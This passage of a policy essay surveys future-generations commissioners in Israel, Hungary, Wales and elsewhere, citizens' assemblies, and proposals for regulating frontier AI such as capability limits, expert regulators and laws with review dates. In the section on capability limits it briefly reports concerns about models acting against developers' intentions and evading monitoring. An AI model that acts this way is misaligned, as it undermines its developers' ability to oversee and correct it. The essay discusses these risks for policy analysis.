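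Hungary's new constitution, which took effect on 1 January 2012, merged the country's separate ombudsmen into one office. The commissioner for future generations became a deputy, who can't order a polluter to stop, sue one, or go to the Constitutional Court without the chief ombudsman. Fülöp resigned that year. In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), he recalled that an attempt to abolish the post altogether failed because hundreds of campaign groups and religious organisations defended it.

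Shoham's powers probably brought about the end of his office, but the evidence is weaker in Fülöp's case. The reform that ended Fülöp's office also ended the separate offices for civil rights and national minorities, which had no such powers. Krajnyák found no official explanation for the merger, and adds that Fülöp seldom used his strongest powers. Only a two-thirds majority of parliament could dismiss him, but this safeguard failed because one party alliance won two thirds of the seats in 2010.

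Nobody is obliged to respond to the deputy's proposals, according to the website of Hungary's Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Some have still had large effects, although the deputy had no veto. In 2017 the Constitutional Court relied on an opinion from the deputy and the chief ombudsman when it ruled that the state could not sell protected nature areas without legal guarantees for their preservation. In 2018 the court struck down a rule allowing unlimited drilling of groundwater wells, after the country's president used the deputy's arguments to challenge it.

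### Wales and the M4 relief road

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to pursue seven national well-being goals and take account of the long term in their decisions. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, whose office costs less than £2 million a year. The commissioner mainly advises and encourages. The commissioner's strongest power is to review how a public body makes decisions. The body must cooperate and reply to the commissioner's recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them.

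The most famous test of the Act came in 2019, when the Welsh Government had to decide whether to build 23 kilometres of motorway around Newport, at a cost of £1.4 billion (BBC News, 2019), to relieve congestion on the M4. Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, had opposed the road at a public inquiry. She argued that the scheme was 25 years old, ignored trends such as driverless cars and growing rail travel, and would leave future generations to pay for it. The inquiry's inspector still recommended building the road.

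The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road for two separate reasons, set out in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* (Drakeford 2019). His cabinet had decided in April that it was unaffordable, so approving it would have achieved nothing. He would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage the road would do to the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland.

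Howe called the decision brave, and it did draw political opposition. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) quotes a business group that called it a "dark day for the Welsh economy". But the decision is weak evidence that the Act made the government more far-sighted, because a government that cared only about its current budget would also have cancelled the road. A road is itself a policy investment, and the inspector thought this one was probably good value.

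Drakeford's second reason is better evidence, since protecting a wetland benefits people for a very long time. Howe may have influenced him, but the government doesn't seem to have accepted her view of the law. *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) reported two weeks later that Howe had arranged a meeting with officials to discuss fundamental differences over how to interpret the Act.

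### What ten years of the Welsh Act achieved

The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, published the latest official review, *Fit for the Future?*, in March 2026. It found mixed results and slow progress. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals. A year earlier, the Auditor General had found that the Act was "changing conversations" and influencing some plans, but not producing the system-wide change its supporters intended.

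Some of the work done under the Act is paperwork. Councils and other local services must jointly write a well-being assessment and a plan every five years, and the Vale of Glamorgan Council said this took up nearly half of each five-year period. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which organisations adopt the Act's language while working against its aims. This can happen because the Act requires bodies to show that they have considered the future, which they can do in a well-written report without changing any decisions.

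Walker and the Auditor General both wanted the government to do more to encourage spending on prevention, a kind of policy investment that tends to be cut when budgets are tight. Walker recommended that ministers set aside money for prevention and increase it over time. Ministers rejected this recommendation, one of the most important, because they wanted public bodies to control their own budgets.

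Critics often say the Act lacks enforcement power. Several organisations told the committee that nobody had successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision. Howe is the only commissioner to have used the power of review, and she did so only twice, though she said that threatening a review had sometimes been enough. Reviews are expensive, and the government funds the commissioner's office. Walker could no longer save money for future reviews because accounting rules had changed.

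The committee recommended letting the commissioner bring legal challenges, but opposed much stronger powers because they might spoil the office's relationship with public bodies. Two academics had warned the committee about Israel's experience. The committee also wanted the Welsh parliament, rather than ministers, to appoint and fund the commissioner. This arrangement, which Israel's commissioner also had, would help a commissioner who annoyed ministers but wouldn't protect one who annoyed the parliament.

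The committee left its recommendations for the government that took office after the May 2026 election and asked for a review of the Act by June 2027.

### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's parliament set up the Committee for the Future in 1993. Its 17 members are all members of parliament, usually senior figures in their parties. Krajnyák describes the committee as a think tank on the future, science and technology. It can report on the country's long-term prospects and advise other committees, but it has none of an ombudsman's powers. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply.

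The committee took an interest in AI early. It has published long surveys of emerging technologies, including AI. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made language models famous, it questioned one of them, OpenAI's GPT-3, at a hearing.

The committee is hard to connect to any particular law. Its influence probably comes from educating its own members, some of whom later become ministers. A minister who spent four years on the committee has already heard arguments that he or she might never have read in a commissioner's report. This kind of influence threatens nobody, which may be why the committee has lasted more than 30 years, but it also lets a government ignore the committee without consequence.

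### What citizens decide after a weekend of discussion

Elected politicians may hesitate to follow a commissioner who wants voters to make sacrifices. They might be more willing if voters supported the sacrifice after learning about it. A deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, tests whether voters would. Researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss balanced information and question experts, and then survey them again.

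Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls of their customers. The share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent on average. In 1999 the state required power companies to add 2,000 megawatts of renewable capacity within a decade, and Texas went on to generate more wind power than any other state. The polls contributed to this growth, as did federal tax credits and strong winds.

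The result fits the survey experiments in which doubt about whether a policy would work deterred people more than impatience did. A weekend discussing energy with experts can reduce that doubt, but politicians answer to everyone, and most people don't take part. If 1,000 people out of a million take part and their support rises from 52 to 84 per cent, support in the whole population rises from 52 to only about 52.03 per cent.

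Citizens' assemblies usually meet for longer and write recommendations. Ireland's assembly discussed climate change in 2017, and 80 per cent of its members said they were willing to pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities. The government later passed a law to raise the carbon tax every year until 2030, but it did not adopt the tax on farming emissions that 89 per cent of members had supported. Ireland's farmers are well organised, and an assembly can't lobby for its proposals because it dissolves after it reports.

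President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. In early 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their work into account. Macron's promise was popular when he made it but hard to keep, and the convention could not hold him to it.

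### Assemblies on AI

In early 2024, when Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, it asked a panel of 60 randomly chosen residents for their views on AI in Europe. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March, and the panel finished in April. The panel's advice came too late to change Europe's main AI law, though it could still influence later policy.

Taiwan timed its consultation better. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 people, and 447 of them took part in online discussions about false information, including fraudulent advertisements that used AI to impersonate famous people. Participants wanted platforms to verify who paid for advertisements and to share responsibility for victims' losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar requirements.

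The participants and the government had the same aim, and fraud was already costing voters money. The case therefore shows that a government can act quickly on citizens' advice about AI, but not that it would make sacrifices now to prevent harm decades away.

A deliberative poll could investigate that more directly by asking people how much they would pay for safety tests on frontier models, both before and after they heard from AI companies, safety researchers and experts on China. The organisers could also ask some participants to speak for later generations, as in Future Design. If support held up, politicians would have better evidence than an ordinary survey can provide.

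### The UN declaration and the EU's citizens' panel

A 2013 report by the UN Secretary-General suggested a high commissioner or special envoy for future generations. Ten years later, Krajnyák noted that countries had adopted none of the report's proposals. In September 2024, UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, promising to consider later generations when making decisions. The declaration isn't legally binding and created no office to investigate governments that break the promise. The General Assembly plans to review progress during the session that begins in September 2028.

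A government can sign the declaration and leave office before anyone reviews what it did. The review is still useful because it gives campaigners a date by which to demand an answer. It would be more useful if the declaration contained targets, because without them a government can always claim to have considered the future.

The European Union has gone a little further. One of its commissioners is responsible for intergenerational fairness. In November 2025, after three months of discussion, a panel of 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member countries gave him 24 recommendations. The European Commission planned to use them in its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, due in 2026. A strategy can guide the laws the Commission proposes, but it doesn't bind the member governments or the European Parliament, which have to approve those laws.

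### Does a veto survive?

New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, which dates from 1986, is one of the oldest such offices. It mainly investigates and advises. Krajnyák credits it with a major role in the country's Zero Carbon Act of 2019, which set up a system of carbon budgets like Britain's.

| Body | Strongest power | Decision it may have influenced | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
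| Israel's commissioner | Delaying bills | Mandatory pension law | Abolished in 2007 |
| Hungary's commissioner | Going to court | Forestry bill | Merged into another office in 2012 |
| Hungary's deputy since 2012 | Advice | Ban on unlimited well drilling | Still exists |
| Wales's commissioner | Reviews that require a reply | M4 relief road | Still exists |
| Finland's committee | Reports and advice | No clear example | Still exists |
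| New Zealand's commissioner | Investigation and advice | Zero Carbon Act | Still exists |

Bodies that can advise but not veto can change decisions, including some important ones. Their advice seems to work best when it is easy to follow or when someone with more power takes it up, as Hungary's Constitutional Court did. Bodies with vetoes have a worse record, but there are only two cases, and Hungary's may have been merged for reasons other than its powers. The survival of weak bodies isn't proof of success, since they may last partly because nobody gains much by abolishing them.

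Even a strong power might be of little use to a commissioner. Suppose that the governing parties lose 1 unit of support for each bill a commissioner delays, and that abolishing the post would lose them 5 units once, through bad publicity. If the commissioner delays one bill a year, the parties lose 4 units over a four-year term, so they keep the post. If the commissioner delays two a year, they lose 8, so they abolish it. A commissioner who understands this will delay no more than five bills in a term, however many the law allows.

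This fits Shoham's reluctance to use his power openly. It also suggests that making a post harder to abolish can do more than giving it extra powers. If abolition harmed the governing parties by 10 units instead of 5, the commissioner could safely delay twice as many bills with no change in the law. Hungary's campaign groups and churches raised that harm enough to save a deputy, but not the deputy's right to sue. A new commissioner for AI would start without such allies and might do well to find some before blocking anything.

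## The case for and against insulating AI policy from elections

Besides a commissioner who can delay bills, proposals for governing AI in late 2026 included an expert regulator, limits on how capable AI may become before safeguards are ready, and laws with built-in expiry or review dates. Each would make AI policy depend less on who had won the last election. Critics think such designs are undemocratic or unworkable, and some of the designs could speed up the AI race.

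### An expert regulator

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want the US Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, protect people's data and encourage competition among technology companies. They think the government relies too heavily on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Companies could plan more easily around a published standard, and a president would find it harder to bargain one away.

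Several technology executives prefer a lighter design. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress, under the supervision of a government agency. A FINRA for AI would have no comparable laws to enforce.

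In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) suggests a stronger body with five members, who could investigate companies, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He is unsure whether they should also license models.

Sunstein sees a good argument for making the commission independent, but doubts that the Supreme Court would allow it. As a substitute, a president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause. No court could enforce that promise, but Sunstein thinks it could still matter.

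### Limits that depend on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. They suggested basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

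The timetable would therefore depend on technical progress instead of the electoral calendar. If capabilities jumped a month before an election, the limit would apply that month, while nobody would have to bear the burden of a pause during a ten-year stall in progress.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability pᵢ at each of N places in a text, then

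loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in six, its perplexity falls to 6. A limit would stop companies from going below a certain perplexity.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea on 4 December but found three drawbacks in the measure. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. The table uses Anthropic's internal capability scores for four OpenAI models, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

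| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

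Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These measures address the gap in the table, but each is harder to define than perplexity, so companies nearing a limit would have more to dispute.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Until somebody settles those questions, the proposal is closer to a statement of intent than a commitment device.

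Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also proposed making companies wait after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has so far adopted only 14, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The wait Anthropic has adopted alone is less than a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its competitors had to do the same. One would expect this gap if competition, and not only doubt about the danger, were holding companies back.

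### Laws with review dates

A legislature can also set a date when a law expires or legislators must reconsider it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would also extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information until fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

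Congress often fails to agree, so a provision that reaches its expiry date will most likely lapse. The effect depends on the provision: if a ban on state rules lapses, states get their powers back, but if a testing requirement lapses, companies can stop testing. A legislature worried about short-termism would therefore put expiry dates on exemptions and require only a review of safeguards, which would stay in force unless it voted to change them.

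### Why give the future more weight?

The simplest argument for longer horizons is that short-term politics neglects the long-term interests of people alive today as well as those of future generations. The political theorist Caney makes this argument in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*. He would keep elected politicians in charge but make it harder for them to ignore the long term. A package of reforms he published in 2016 includes a government plan for the long term, a parliamentary committee for the future, an annual day of debate on the subject and an independent advisory council.

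In 2021, John and MacAskill argued that future people will probably greatly outnumber the living, so even a small improvement in later generations' prospects could matter enormously. They proposed research institutions inside government, assessments of how new laws would affect posterity, citizens' assemblies with a mandate to consider the future, and a legislative chamber devoted to future generations. The research institutions and assessments could inform a vote on AI testing, and the chamber could help decide it.

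Thompson bases his case on what he calls democratic trusteeship, the idea that the present generation should protect the democratic process itself so that future citizens keep competent control over their collective decisions. This is a narrower goal than protecting the welfare of everyone who will ever live. A trustee has to leave people in 2100 able to choose between national parks and faster computers, but doesn't have to guess which they will want.

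This principle fits AI unusually well. If people lost control of a very powerful system, or a handful of people used one to dominate everyone else, future citizens would have no collective decisions left to make. But trusteeship also counts against extreme insulation, because a regulator that nobody could ever overrule would take control away from future citizens too, however wise its first members were. Thompson's view therefore more clearly supports a body that can delay irreversible decisions than one that can make them.

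### Consent

One objection to an AI commission is that its unelected members would decide which technologies other people may use. The usual reply is that elected legislators create the commission, define its task and can abolish it. That reply is reasonable for technical questions, such as whether a model can break into a bank's computers. It is much weaker if the commission also has to decide how much risk of a catastrophe to accept for faster medical research, because expertise in AI doesn't settle that question.

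Emmelhainz's bolder reply, in *Intergenerational Legitimacy*, is that decisions that ignore their effects on future generations are at least partly illegitimate, so using experts to represent those generations makes democracy more complete. But future people can't choose or dismiss these experts. Two experts could claim to speak for the same unborn citizens and recommend opposite policies, one to protect them from an accident and the other to keep them from losing a cure.

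If unelected regulators don't govern frontier AI, companies often do, and they are unelected too. In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to decide the bounds of AI democratically, but admitted that the company didn't know how to design a process for this. In 2026 Altman and Brockman still thought society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they addressed their proposal for limits to other AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down.

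Public opinion also weakens the objection. Most Americans told pollsters in 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, so a strict regulator, even one insulated from elections, could be closer to what voters want than Congress is. That would not justify every decision the regulator made.

### Binding later majorities

A majority that makes its policy hard to reverse may be protecting its successors from temptation or imposing its own mistakes on them. Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to bind the next. In 1789 he calculated that laws should expire after 19 years, by which time most of the adults who had approved them would be dead. Agmon's *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* examines his model.

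Jefferson's rule that laws should expire after 19 years does not fully solve the problem of consent. Someone who comes of age a year after the vote lives for 18 years under laws that other people approved, and those who voted against the laws never consented to them either. The rule would also have allowed almost any AI policy, because most AI laws are likely to stop being useful long before 19 years have passed.

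Failing to act can also bind later majorities. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them, and no later parliament can get them back. But if a safeguard that blocks the release proves too cautious, parliament can repeal it. In such cases, a temporary delay leaves later voters with more choices than an immediate release does.

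But caution can also do irreversible harm. If a needless two-year delay holds up a treatment, repealing the delay does not help the patients who have already died. Long delays can also entrench the companies that are already ahead. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest for slowing a few dangerous capabilities and weak as a reason to slow down everything called AI.

How hard a law is to repeal also matters. If repeal required two thirds of the votes instead of a simple majority, slightly more than a third of legislators could keep a bad rule in force against everyone else. Requiring two majority votes a few months apart would still prevent a rushed repeal before an election, but would let a lasting majority repeal the law.

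### Rules that go out of date

Amodei's reasons for opposing detailed regulation in 2023 and 2024 illustrate this objection well. Anthropic suspected that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or cause disasters by itself, but nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Amodei (2026) argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that rules written then could have created pointless paperwork while missing the most serious risks. Anthropic instead supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for mandatory testing, with power to block a release, similar to American aviation regulation.

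Perplexity tracked AI capability well while most progress came from pretraining, but less well once reinforcement learning improved. A legislature that had written a perplexity limit into law would have needed to amend it within a few years.

Letting experts update the tests under a fixed legal procedure would help only if the regulator can act quickly and has a reason to. Broughel (2026) warns in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that giving agencies better tools without changing their incentives may produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions.

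Frequent reviews help a law keep up with new AI models, but they also make its safeguards less likely to last. If companies release a new model every four months, a law reviewed every three years has to cover nine models between reviews, which is a reason to review it more often. But if a safeguard has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each review, its chance of surviving five annual reviews is only 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. A company might then decide against building a testing laboratory, because the safeguard would probably be gone within five years.

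One option is for experts to revise the tests for AI systems every few months, while legislators reconsider the basic duty to test much less often. A jump in capability could also trigger an early review, so nobody would have to guess the right interval in advance.

### Capture by industry

A regulator that doesn't fear voters may come to depend on the companies it regulates, which have the information, the experts and well-paid jobs for officials who leave. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised Hassabis's proposal for a FINRA-style body, which gives some grounds for suspicion. They also cite the campaign group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA adequately polices stockbrokers, even with a government agency backing it. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed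 idea, so not every executive expects to control one.

An episode in November 2026 shows how much outsiders depend on AI companies for information. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive in a race, but the redactions left readers unable to check much of the evidence.

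METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether they affected METR's findings. A government regulator could go further, with a legal right to see everything and to share it with a second body that has security clearance. That body could then tell Congress if the regulator had been too lenient with a company.

Elected politicians can be captured too, and unlike regulators they need money for campaigns. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, reports that Congress has just over half as many committee staff as at the peak in the early 1990s, and that lobbyists heavily influence or even write many bills. Congress also had its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants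 to bring that expertise back.

Insulating AI policy from elections shifts industry influence from the legislature to the regulator. A regulator is probably harder to capture than a legislature if it is funded by a fixed levy, can inspect models without permission, and makes its officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. Without those protections, it may well be easier to capture, because few voters would notice.

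### Deepening democracy instead

Michael MacKenzie lists electoral cycles among the causes of short-term thinking, but he denies that democracy is inherently short-sighted. In his 2021 book *Future Publics*, he argues that communities need more inclusive and deliberative politics to act for the long term, because people have to work out together what future they want. He has also proposed a legislative chamber of randomly selected citizens, who would not face election. On this view, removing AI policy from politics would treat voters as the problem and deprive them of discussions that could make them more far-sighted.

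*The Future as a Democratic Resource* supports part of this argument by describing how visions of the future help people criticise the present, act together and stay committed when progress is difficult. A party that campaigned for a specific future with AI might win more lasting support for a safeguard than a regulator that simply announced it.

The evidence on voting supports MacKenzie more than it supports those who distrust voters. Democracies don't seem more short-sighted than autocracies, and in experiments, groups protected a shared pool of resources far better when they voted. But citizens' assemblies have had trouble getting governments to follow their advice, and a randomly selected chamber with real power would be a major constitutional change. Its members would also have to make decisions about secret tests of dangerous models, which they could not discuss with their neighbours.

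MacKenzie's remedy can be combined with an expert regulator. Randomly selected citizens could recommend how much risk to accept and what they would give up to reduce it, legislators could vote on the recommendation, and the regulator could judge whether a particular model met the standard. The main dispute is over whose judgment should prevail when the citizens and the regulator disagree. MacKenzie's approach would require the regulator to give way to citizens who had heard the evidence, while supporters of strong insulation would let the regulator hold out, at least for a while, in case the citizens were wrong.

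### Could a longer horizon make the race worse?

A far-sighted government may care more about both avoiding a catastrophe and winning. Whether it races harder depends on which concern grows faster. In the model from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a country that expects its rival to hold back builds powerful AI if the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the damage from a catastrophe. The numbers in the table are invented.

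| Government's horizon | W | D | Builds if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Long, both effects grow equally | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| Long, prize grows more | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Long, damage grows more | 1.5 | 12 | 11% |

A government would be in the third row if it expected victory to bring decades of dominance but thought a catastrophe would mean a bad year followed by recovery. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent, a longer horizon would lead it to race when it would otherwise have been willing to hold back. A government that thought a catastrophe could end human history would be in the fourth row. A longer horizon therefore helps only when leaders also believe that the damage could be permanent. Institutions that study the risks may do more good than those that only keep leaders in office.

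Someone can look far ahead and still want to compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, but he supports slowing down enough to be safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's own effort to lead pushes others to race towards superintelligence too.

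Patience can also delay a treaty, since in Fearon's bargaining model patient governments hold out longer for better terms. And a council with a mandate to secure the nation's long-term power might become the most determined supporter of the AI race. These are reasons to make a long-term body responsible only for safety.

### What if there isn't time?

Longer terms of office may come too late. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that during 2027 automated AI researchers would surpass leading human teams working without AI, unless developers deliberately slowed down (Teige, 2026, *AI Warnings Demand Public Control*). Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so if the forecast is right, even a leader who thought only about the current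 term would have good reason to act.

Changing terms of office would also be slow. In the United States it would require a constitutional amendment, which needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states.

Speed of response then matters more than the length of a term. A safeguard prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to comply < time until the harm

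Suppose a dangerous capability would cause harm four months after it first appeared. A regulator could act in time if it took one month to notice the capability and another to decide what to do, and the company took a third to comply. A Congress that took two years to pass a law would be too late, no matter how much its members cared about the future.

McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggests that companies publish two "clocks", the time they take to build a system and the time they take to check one. A company can do this without waiting for a law or a treaty. McKee also wants a named supervisor with authority to stop the system, and evidence that someone has used or tested that authority. If checking takes longer than building, the gap will keep growing unless someone slows the building. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would give evaluators time to catch up.

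Powers that let the government act quickly are easy to misuse. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June took effect quickly and ended just as quickly through private talks. A president could use the same kind of power to punish a company that had supported an opponent. Congress could reduce this danger by letting a regulator halt a model immediately but requiring a court to confirm the order within, say, 30 days.

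The emergency powers should come first, but slower reforms could still be useful because the forecasts may be wrong. If there is an even chance that decisive AI will take longer than one term, an agency that opens in 2029 has an even chance of being useful.

### Which design fits which fault?

The best design depends on why governments neglect AI safeguards in the first place.

| Main fault | What should help most | What would probably do little |
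|---|---|---|
| Voters' distrust | Published test results and safeguards that a new government can't quietly cancel | Longer terms of office |
| Politicians' incentives | A regulator they can't easily dismiss, or limits agreed well in advance | More advice to ministers |
| Lobbying | Experts inside Congress and a legal right to inspect models | A self-regulatory body |
| Foreign rivalry | Common limits that each country can verify | Insulation in one country only |

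If voters reject safeguards because they don't expect governments to deliver, secrecy will make things worse. A regulator could publish how many models it had tested, what it had found and what companies had fixed. Voters would then see some of the benefit before the next election. A citizens' assembly could help too, provided the government had to respond publicly to its recommendations.

Politicians who understand the danger but fear the political consequences of acting need someone else to take the unpopular decision, or a rule they agreed to before they knew whose model it would stop. More information won't change their minds. Since an American president can now probably dismiss most regulators at will, a licensing law may protect a safeguard better than a promise that the regulator will be independent. In *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026*, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) say researchers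 still need to work out how to protect an agency's work across changes of administration.

Officials' resistance to lobbying depends more on where they get their information than on how long their terms are. A legislator with a six-year term but no technical staff will still have to ask a company what its model can do. Rebuilding committee staff would cost much less than creating a new agency and could begin with the next budget, though companies would still have more experts than Congress.

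Insulating AI policy from elections can help with foreign rivalry, because a rival has more reason to trust a promise to hold back if the next president can't cancel it. But a country that binds itself alone may fall behind, and its voters would then have good reason to want the rule repealed. A conditional law, like the one Britain could pass while it waits for the G20, would avoid this if it took effect only after inspectors confirmed that the main rivals were following the same limits.
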